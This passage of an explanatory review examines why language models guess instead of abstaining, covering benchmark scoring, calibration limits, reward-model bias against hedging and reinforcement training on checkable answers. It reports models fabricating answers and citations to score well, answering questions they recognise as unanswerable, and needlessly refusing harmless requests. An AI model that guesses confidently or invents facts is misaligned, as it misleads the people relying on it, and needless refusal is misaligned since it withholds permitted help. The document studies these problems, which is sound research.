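Without the instruction, o4-mini led by 4.6 percentage points on accuracy, so a table listing only accuracy would put it first. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini moved ahead by 1.6 points, while o4-mini hardly changed because it had already been answering almost everything. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often, which a reader of the table could have mistaken for greater knowledge.

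When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. The 9% is an estimate, because some of its other answers may have changed between the two runs. But a model that abstained at random would have shown no such gap, so GPT-5-mini had some ability to tell which questions it was likely to get wrong.

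OpenAI's own earlier figures for the two models, which Kalai and colleagues used in a summary for the company's website, differ somewhat. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The gap in accuracy is smaller, but o4-mini still got more right.

### From scoreboards to behavior

None of this yet shows that benchmarks make models guess, since they measure finished models and developers need not train on them. Kalai and colleagues concede in the summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In the Nature paper they describe an indirect route, in which developers use scores throughout a model's development to choose data, architectures and training methods. If one version of a model guesses and another abstains, the one that guesses will have higher accuracy, and the developer is more likely to keep it. Developers may also abandon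 a method that reduces errors if it lowers accuracy. One such method, a simple consistency check, lowered accuracy in all four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tried it on.

This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues document no case in which a developer rejected a more careful model because of its score. In their own example, OpenAI released the more careful GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower. GPT-5-mini may have scored higher on other tests, but its caution on factual questions evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

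The benchmarks also differ from the behavior they are supposed to explain. Most of the ten test reasoning, mathematics, programming or following instructions. They would make a model guess at birthdays only if a habit of always attempting an answer carried over from exams to ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues assume that it does when they describe models as always being in exam mode. But a short instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered from 63.2% to 1.5%. A developer could apparently add such an instruction to the test to get the higher score, and still offer the public a model that abstains.

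The link would be more direct if developers used the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that they do, and that this makes guessing and checking a better strategy than giving up, but it does not test the causal claim.

Selection could also favor guessing even without an accuracy table. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents an economic model in which an evaluator compares answers from two systems, only one of which has access to the truth, and tries to pick the better-informed one. The uninformed system does best by making up answers that look like informed ones, and the evaluator can't always tell them apart. The paper applies this mainly to post-training, but also to competition between products. In the basic version, false answers follow the same overall distribution as true ones. Made-up birthdays, for instance,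 would be spread over the year much as real ones are, so the overall pattern of dates wouldn't show that they were invented. If this is right, better benchmark scoring would leave part of the incentive in place, because raters and customers who can't check an answer would still prefer a confident one.

Three of the Nature paper's four authors, Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, work or have worked at OpenAI. The fourth, Vempala, is at Georgia Tech and declares no competing interests. The affiliation has no bearing on the proofs, which anyone can check, but it matters more for the claim that scores drive development, because the authors were well placed to know how OpenAI selects its models but published no internal evidence. Their explanation also puts much of the responsibility on tests that the whole field shares, and less on the choices of individual companies.

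### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer always produces a next word, so in their view it can't withhold an answer, and the word "guessing" wrongly implies that it had an alternative. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true. Rewards may therefore change the style of its answers but can't teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they report that the model gave no false answers in their tests when an external program checked each claim against a structured database and forced the model to abstain if the check failed.

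The claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer is hard to accept, because it can generate the words "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and call abstention just another learned pattern, with no knowledge behind it. But the pattern is useful if it appears on the right questions. GPT-5-mini's withheld answers were far more likely to be wrong than the ones it gave, which would be surprising if it had no usable information about its own accuracy. The database experiment shows that an outside check can work where a database covers the subject, but it doesn't show that changes to training would fail. Kalai and colleagues had already pointed out that their analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so the statistical pressure would affect other designs too.

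A narrower version of the objection is stronger. Yona and colleagues argue that models often lack the information to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and scoring can't reward a model for using information it doesn't have. Abstaining more would then mean withholding many right answers. Developers may be unwilling to do that, whatever the leaderboards reward, because it makes the product less useful. GPT-5-mini lost only about 6 right answers per hundred questions while avoiding 56 wrong ones, but a model whose guesses are right more often would lose more right answers.

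Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some asked for well-known publications or court cases, others for real but obscure ones, and others for works that did not exist. Naboulsi registered predictions in advance, then compared openly available models at successive stages of training.

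Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, which fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. However, fabrication was predicted to rise most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. Explicitly asking for citations also increased fabrication much more in post-trained models than in raw ones, but Naboulsi acknowledges that the post-trained models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward is responsible.

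### Why stronger models would guess more

Even if scoreboards encourage guessing, that alone does not explain why a stronger model would guess more than a weaker one. The proof about right-or-wrong scoring holds for any test-taker, however much it knows. The bound on pretraining errors depends on the training data and calibration, and has no term for model size.

An example from Kalai and colleagues may add to this explanation. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. More knowledge can therefore create more borderline cases. However, Kalai and colleagues use the example to argue that even small models can identify questions they can't answer, not to explain why larger models abstain less.

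The proof also raises the possibility that accuracy scoring discourages abstention more in stronger models. Under this scoring, answering instead of abstaining raises the expected score by *p*, the chance of being right. A model with no idea of someone's birthday gains an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing, while one that has narrowed it down to three dates gains a third of a point. The better-informed model loses over a hundred times as much by abstaining, so a developer looking at accuracy would have more reason to train caution out of it. But a stronger model is also unsure about fewer questions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

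The evidence does not fit a simple version of either idea. GPT-5-mini is newer than o4-mini and was slightly more accurate when both models guessed, yet it abstained far more often without the instruction. The same company made both models and faced much the same leaderboards each time. All developers face these public leaderboards, so they can help explain why models in general guess, but not why leading models in late 2026 differ so widely in how often they guess. In Zhou and colleagues' study, wrong answers became more common with scale even among raw models, which had not yet had the post-training that is supposed to preserve the habit of guessing.

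## Second explanation: models learn more facts without learning where their knowledge ends

Yona and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a stronger model would guess more than a weaker one, which right-or-wrong scoring cannot explain on its own. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, while their awareness of which facts they lack has improved much less. They also conjecture that this awareness is hard to improve, which would leave developers choosing between models that make mistakes and models that withhold many right answers. Their argument covers short questions with clear answers, put to models that can't look anything up.

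### Adding facts is easier than marking what is missing

Google's Gemini models illustrate the first part of this explanation, that models learn more facts. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models without search on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of them. Google DeepMind (2025) later reported accuracy of 54.5% for that model and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model must have known more facts or recalled them better, because the older one already attempted almost every question and abstaining never adds a right answer.

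Learning more facts also reduces errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 44% of the questions wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro got at most 28% wrong. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page about the same test, *SimpleQA Verified*, that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro still declined only 2% of the questions when given no further instructions.

Knowledge and caution can also improve separately. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own factual test, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, perhaps because of its size and the computation used to train it. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, mainly because it guessed less. Developers can evidently make a model more cautious, but the conjecture is about whether they can do it without losing many right answers.

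Training examples are part of the difficulty. A mathematician's date of birth is the same for every model, but "I don't know" is the right response only for a model that hasn't learned the date. If developers write a fixed set of "I don't know" examples, some will concern facts the model already knows, and more will as it keeps learning. Yona and colleagues warn that these mismatched examples teach a model to express doubt about things it knows, and that confident examples about facts it hasn't learned teach it to sound sure of things it doesn't know.

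They also cite proofs that no computable model can learn every fact. The proofs show that some ignorance will always remain, but not that a model must fail to recognize what it doesn't know.

### The price of withholding errors

A well-calibrated model may correctly estimate that a quarter of its answers are wrong without being able to identify which ones. Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers such a model would have to withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. They generated 25,000 imaginary answers, three-quarters of them right, and gave each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Right answers tended to score higher (a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, averaging about 0.64) than wrong ones (Beta(1, 1.3), averaging about 0.43), but the two groups overlapped considerably. The researchers then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any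 remaining loss of right answers would come from the overlap. Finally, they raised the score required for an answer step by step and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

If the model never abstains, it answers 75 of every 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly. Cutting the wrong answers to 5 discards 52% of the right ones, which leaves about 36. The model now abstains on 59 questions, 39 of which it would have answered correctly. About one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions. If the target were 5% of the answers given, the same score distributions imply that the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers.

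The simulated scores have an AUROC of 0.71, so a right answer has a 71% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, cutting errors from 25% to 5% discards about 28% of the right answers. Keeping that loss below 5% requires an AUROC of at least 0.95. Yona and colleagues found that published studies of factual questions mostly report values between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when writing biographies.

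Those models are old, but some newer results are similar. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two small open models had assigned a probability of at least 95%. The best signal for finding errors among them had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73. Withholding the least certain fifth of the answers raised accuracy on the rest by only 3 to 5.5 percentage points. In the most favorable case, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, so about half of the withheld answers were right. This is a hard test because it excludes the answers to which the models assigned lower probabilities.

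Training a model to be better calibrated can weaken its discrimination. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that RLCR, a training method meant to make confidence match accuracy, made all three tested models worse at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones.

Losing right answers gives a developer a reason to let a model answer. In the simulation, avoiding one wrong answer means losing about two right ones, so caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. The cautious version has a net score of 31, compared with 50 for the version that answers everything. Yona and colleagues call the lost right answers a "utility tax" and write that companies are often unwilling to accept it, though they cite no company's internal decisions. The incentive would exist even without leaderboards, because a customer who gets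 "I don't know" to 59 questions out of 100, when the model could have answered most of them correctly, has a good reason to try a competitor.

### Why abstaining costs more as models learn more

The number of right answers a model loses by abstaining also depends on how much it knows. GPT-5-mini lost few on SimpleQA because most of its guesses were wrong, not because it was exceptionally good at telling which were right. When allowed to abstain, it gave about 27% fewer right answers and 73% fewer wrong ones than when told to guess. Treating its choice to answer or abstain as a two-level confidence signal gives an AUROC of about 0.73.

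The same reasoning applies to models with different amounts of knowledge. Suppose three models would get 40%, 75% and 95% of questions right if they answered everything, and all three have confidence scores with the distributions in Yona and colleagues' simulation. Each answers whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which maximizes its net score. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

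| Right if it answered everything | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19 | 12 | 69 | 15% |
| 75 | 72 | 20 | 8 | 72% |
| 95 | 95 | 5 | under 1 | 97% |

The three models are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they follow the same rule. Yet the second abstains far less than the first and gives more wrong answers, as stronger models did in the studies. More knowledge is enough to produce this pattern, without any change in scoring or tone. The third model gives few wrong answers because there are few questions it would get wrong, but it answers almost all of those. The calculation assumes that models stay equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones as they learn more, which only experiments on real models can establish.

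### The map of models on SimpleQA Verified

Yona and colleagues plotted the 13 models' attempted accuracy against their accuracy. A model that answers everything lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal, and abstaining moves a model above it. An ideal model would be in the top right corner, with many right answers and few wrong ones. The table shows seven of the 13 models, with overall error rates calculated from Haas and colleagues' published figures.

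| Model | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Abstained | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 1.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 5.4% | 43.7% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 23.8% | 3.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 42.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 36.9% | 66.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2% | 24.2% | 57.8% | 32.0% |

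Eight of the 13 models attempted more than 94% of the questions and lay close to the diagonal. Four attempted between 34% and 42% and had low accuracy. When Claude Opus 4 answered, it was right about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave only about a third as many correct answers. No model was in the top right corner, which Yona and colleagues take as a sign that models could not separate their errors from their knowledge well enough to get there.

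The map is weaker evidence than the simulation, because a model's position depends on how much it knows as well as on how well it recognizes what it doesn't know. Claude Opus 4 may have withheld many right answers, or it may have known less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find out which, researchers would have to make it answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. Haas and colleagues also favored questions that leading models had got wrong, which helped keep the corner empty. Yona helped create the test and works at Google, whose models were among those that rarely declined to answer.

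OpenAI's GPT-5 family fits the idea that models that know more lose more correct answers by abstaining. The full model abstained on 5% of the questions and the mini version on 60%, and the full model gave many more right answers but also more wrong ones. But the loss of correct answers can't fully explain why GPT-5 abstained so rarely. If a model could get 52% of the questions right by answering them all, and its confidence scores were as informative as those in the simulation, it would maximize its net score by abstaining on about 41% of them. Unless GPT-5's confidence was much less informative than that, it answered far more often than would maximize its net score. Either scoring by accuracy alone or a developer's decision to accept more errors would explain the difference.

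Since then, at least one model has come close to the empty corner, though on a different test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and a conditional error rate of 11%, which implies that about 93% of the answers the model attempted were correct. If Gemini 4 Carbon would have got another five to ten questions per hundred right by answering everything, its choices about when to answer had an AUROC of roughly 0.85 to 0.90. That is at or above the top of the range Yona and colleagues found in earlier studies, but below the level at which they expect the loss of right answers to become negligible.

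### Whether models hold a better signal

The main objection is that models may already contain information about where their knowledge ends. Tracking what is true helps a model predict text, so its internal activity may separate true statements from false ones better than its stated confidence does. Methods for reading that activity are new, and better ones might remove much of the difficulty.

Yona and colleagues reply that this search is worthwhile and may ease the trade-off, but that it assumes models represent truth in a single way, even for the most obscure facts. They doubt this because detectors trained on a model's internal activity have generalized poorly to new kinds of questions, and because models produce some false answers with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which developers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training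 did not carry over to hallucinations, and Yona and colleagues infer that the models had no internal record that those answers were false. However, the training may have taught only a narrow habit. Yona and colleagues would rather have models voice their doubts than abstain, because voicing doubt only requires a model to report how sure it is.

An experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* supports both sides. The researchers kept the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model, fixed and trained an add-on to the model to judge whether each answer was right. On trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.779 for the model's own judgment to 0.852 for the add-on. Refitting the model's original score on the same training data left the AUROC at 0.779, so the add-on must have used information that the model's own judgment did not. The share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while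 the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. This improvement came from better separation of right answers from wrong ones, since a change in caution alone would have moved both figures in the same direction.

The add-on was less useful on questions from another collection, Natural Questions. It raised AUROC there too, from 0.648 to 0.787, but at the researchers' confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the system scored worse on average than one that always abstained. The objection is evidently right that a better signal existed, but a system trained to use it on one set of questions could not use it reliably on another.

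### How much better incentives could change

If models already had the information to avoid errors, better scoring could remove most wrong answers while losing few right ones. Under Yona and colleagues' account, a change in incentives alone will move a model along its existing trade-off, so it will give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The next table applies the threshold rule to the simulated model that would get 75 of 100 questions right. Its numbers come directly from the two score distributions.

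| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 75% | 53 | 10 | 37 |
| 9 | 90% | 8 | 1 | 91 |

A penalty of 1 avoids five wrong answers and loses fewer than three right ones. But raising the penalty from 3 to 9 avoids about nine more wrong answers and loses about 44 right ones. Incentives matter a great deal because they determine which row the model ends up in, but none of them gives it 75 right answers and only one wrong one.

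Yona and colleagues therefore urge researchers to judge a method for reducing hallucination by how many right answers the model gives at a fixed error rate. A method that only makes the model decline more often won't raise that number, but one that makes it more aware of what it knows will. They also recommend testing whether the model has become evasive about common facts or less helpful with programming and creative work, because a habit of declining obscure questions can spread to other requests.

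The simulation overestimates how many right answers GPT-5-mini lost in cutting its wrong ones. It lost 27%, but would have lost about 44% if its confidence had been only as informative as the simulated scores. If a developer changed only the incentives and got the same cut in wrong answers while losing almost no right ones, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

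## Third explanation: training for approval and for long reasoning discourages hesitation

Weak self-knowledge is probably only part of the reason GPT-5 abstained so rarely. Two kinds of post-training could also have pushed it to answer. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters may mark down expressions of doubt. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where "I don't know" usually receives no reward. Both kinds of training could discourage hesitation even if nobody compared models on public benchmarks.

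### How ratings can penalize doubt

Training on human ratings usually has three steps. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes answers, and a training algorithm makes those that the reward model scores highly more likely. Any bias in the reward model's scores therefore passes to the language model.

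Under the standard interpretation of the scores, the predicted chance that a rater would prefer an answer scoring *R*₁ to one scoring *R*₂ is 1/(1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)). A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a five-point lead to more than 99%.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied where overconfident language comes from. They are a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who tested 32 older models. In 2023 they gave multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA 2 and Claude models. With a plain prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt.

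They then compared models from successive stages of training, this time prompting each one to state its confidence. The base GPT-3 model and a version fine-tuned on instructions expressed doubt more often than certainty. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings, expressed certainty more often than doubt.

An openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project was strongly biased against hedged answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave it answers to questions about capital cities in 30 different phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Under the standard interpretation of these scores, the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

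The raters' own preference was much weaker. In the datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. The reward model seems to have turned this slight tendency into a near-certainty, although the short test answers may have been unlike most of its training data.

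Raters may have been slightly more likely to reject hedged answers because those answers were more often wrong, rather than because they disliked doubt. The nine language models were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. If the rated texts had a similar gap in accuracy, raters who cared only about correctness would also have rejected hedged answers more often.

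In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by giving reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated high confidence more uniformly after preference training than before it.

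The same researchers showed that the bias in the reward model helps cause the overconfidence. They retrained a reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones, then used it to train language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Compared with models trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model, these models stated confidence levels that better matched their accuracy, and their accuracy was similar or higher.

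Reward models have improved since then, but the bias remains. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that then led a standard reward-model ranking. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Adding a hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

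Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They identified a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers, and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. Afterward, each reward model scored plain answers higher on questions where it could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where it could not. The bias had evidently hidden some useful information about when doubt was appropriate. The correction did not significantly reduce accuracy on a general test of reward models.

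*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), however, found that four reward models favored vague statements more often than people did. A vague answer differs from a hedge because it can avoid the point without admitting doubt. Training a model on these reward models' scores could therefore teach it to cover gaps in its knowledge with generalities, which short-answer tests like SimpleQA would hardly detect.

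These reward models are all open, and the companies behind the main chatbots may have corrected theirs. The results for the BLOOM models also show that ratings can't be the only reason models abstain less.

### Needless refusals and lost customers

Developers also try to make assistants less evasive. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety document published with the models, OpenAI (2025) reports how often they refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. Refusing such requests helps nobody, so it makes sense to train against it. But a model trained not to refuse may also become less likely to say that it doesn't know.

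OpenAI's own figures suggest that how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it declines factual questions can change separately. On the standard version of this test, o3 complied with 84% of the harmless requests and its predecessor, o1, with 86%. Yet o3 answered factual questions about people much more often, so a general decline in refusals does not explain that difference.

A company that tracks satisfaction or repeat visits may also see abstention as a fault, because users could leave an assistant that often declines to answer. Yona and colleagues rely on this commercial argument but offer no usage data.

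Interviews only partly support the commercial argument against abstaining. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy and development research that was designed to abstain when it lacked evidence. Users generally welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work, and some took it as a cue to rephrase the question. But one said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." These users needed a specialist tool for their jobs, so other chatbot users may react differently, and what people say in interviews may not match what they do. To test the argument properly, a company would have to vary how often its chatbot abstains and report how many users return.

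### What happens to "I don't know" when only a right answer earns reward

The other kind of training needs no human raters. Developers give a model math or programming problems that a computer can check, and reward it for right answers. This is how they train many reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. The reward usually follows the same right-or-wrong scoring, under which guessing always beats abstaining, but here the scoring changes the model directly.

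In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose that two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while five wrong answers and one "I don't know" earn nothing. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are each 0.75 above it and the other six attempts are each 0.25 below. The algorithm therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does each wrong answer. If all eight attempts had failed, every score would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

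Abstention therefore loses ground on problems the model sometimes solves. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a formula for the strength of this effect when a model chooses between two kinds of response. Applied to answering and abstaining, with *n* attempts per problem, a share *h* of attempts that give an answer, and a chance *p* that an answer is right, the average push toward answering is

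(*n* − 1) × *h* × (1 − *h*) × *p*.

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gives an answer 80% of the time, the push to stop abstaining is 0.056 when 5% of its answers are right and 0.56 when half are. So if two models abstain equally often, the more capable one gets a stronger push to stop. This could explain why stronger models would guess more, even without a developer comparing scores. But the push weakens once a model solves a problem nearly every time and has stopped abstaining on it.

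The formula also suggests that once a model stops abstaining, it is hard to train it to abstain again. As *h* approaches 1, the push approaches zero in either direction. If the model never says "I don't know" during training, a new reward for that answer has nothing to reinforce.

Training a model on mathematics can also change how it answers questions about birthdays, because the same network produces all its answers. Only experiments can show how far this effect extends.

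### Reinforcement finetuning on mathematics problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran such an experiment on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only right answers, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. They then tested the models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and on questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

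Abstention fell in every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of word problems before the training and 8% afterward, a 73% reduction. Shi and colleagues reported that the largest reductions exceeded 80%. The models' average abstention rates on these questions were already low before the training, between zero and about 20%.

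The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the models after standard training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school mathematics | Accuracy on competition mathematics (AMC) |
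|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to abstain on most of these questions. The smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, perhaps because it output "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce that response. The loss of accuracy was mostly small but not negligible. It was largest on the competition test, which has only 40 questions. A mixture with 50% unanswerable problems reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

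Shi and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. The training rewarded "I don't know" only on defective problems. When a model could not solve a sound problem, abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer. The models may have learned to detect defective problems, which is useful but different from knowing which facts they have learned.

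The high abstention rates on factual questions are also hard to interpret, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable. A model that had started saying "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%, and accuracy on mathematics can't rule this out. To check, Shi and colleagues would have had to include ordinary trivia and count how many right answers the models withheld.

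The training data was also flawed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems, and two of the researchers checked 300 of them and found about 13% defective. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded abstention on problems that had an answer. The loss of abstention under standard training does not depend on these flaws and is the experiment's more reliable result.

### AbstentionBench and the 24% drop

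*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that call for abstention. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The researchers also modified three mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question in each problem.

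Caveats and requests for clarification count as abstention, so the results also cover some hedging. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall, although larger models usually do better on ordinary tests. Reasoning models, however, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where they often invented the missing information.

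The 24% drop is an average over just two pairs of models. DeepSeek R1 Distill is compared with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. These are good comparisons because each reasoning model was built from the model it is compared with. But both reasoning models learned by imitating a stronger model's chains of reasoning, not by earning rewards for right answers. The drop therefore shows what can happen when a model learns to reason, but it doesn't directly test the effect of those rewards.

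Better evidence on the reward comes from Tülu 3, an open project that released its model after each stage of post-training. On most kinds of question, the model abstained more often after learning to imitate good answers, and more often again after training on preferences. It abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing information, however, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage.

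These results fit the explanation based on checkable answers better than the one based on approval. If raters simply disliked doubt, training on preferences should have reduced abstention in Tülu 3, and it mostly did not. But raters may well like an answer that points out a false premise and still dislike "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris", so preference training could discourage hedging on factual questions while increasing abstention on flawed ones.

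Kirichenko and colleagues also raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). Its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of problems and less often on another. They forced the model to give a final answer when it reached the limit, which may itself have discouraged abstention. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 produced mixed results.

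The chains of reasoning often contained more doubt than the final answers. A model might note that information was missing and still give a definite number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the difference. If so, part of the problem is that models recognize an unanswerable question and answer it anyway, and training could correct this more easily than it could teach them to recognize such questions.

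Studies from 2026 extend the result to more models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did better at answering. The reasoning versions' greater skill at solving problems could explain part of that reversal, so the gap may overstate how much of their ability to abstain they lost.

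Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that, on unanswerable problems, the models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Training that penalized further reasoning after that point improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Long reasoning may therefore make models less likely to abstain, by giving them more opportunities to arrive at an unsupported answer.

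*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested newer commercial models on 6,069 instructions for a robot, each paired with an image. Some instructions referred to objects that were missing or could not be identified. Raising the reasoning effort reduced abstention across OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Picking up the wrong object is a different kind of mistake from inventing a fact, but the effect is in the same direction as for s1.1.

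### More right and more wrong claims from o3

OpenAI's April 2025 system card shows a similar change between two of the company's reasoning models. It gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column below assumes that both of OpenAI's figures are percentages of all questions. The card does not state this outright, but on PersonQA the figures add up to well under 100%, as they would if the models had left some questions unanswered.

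| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI writes that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. On PersonQA, it gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions than o1, but also 17 more wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives o3 a score of 26 and o1 a score of 31. o1 was the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good.

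On SimpleQA, o3 gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones than o1. Guessing could explain the whole difference, because o1 would have matched o3's accuracy if it had answered the 9 questions it skipped and got 2 of them right. On PersonQA, o3 may also have known more. OpenAI could have checked whether it did by making o1 answer every question.

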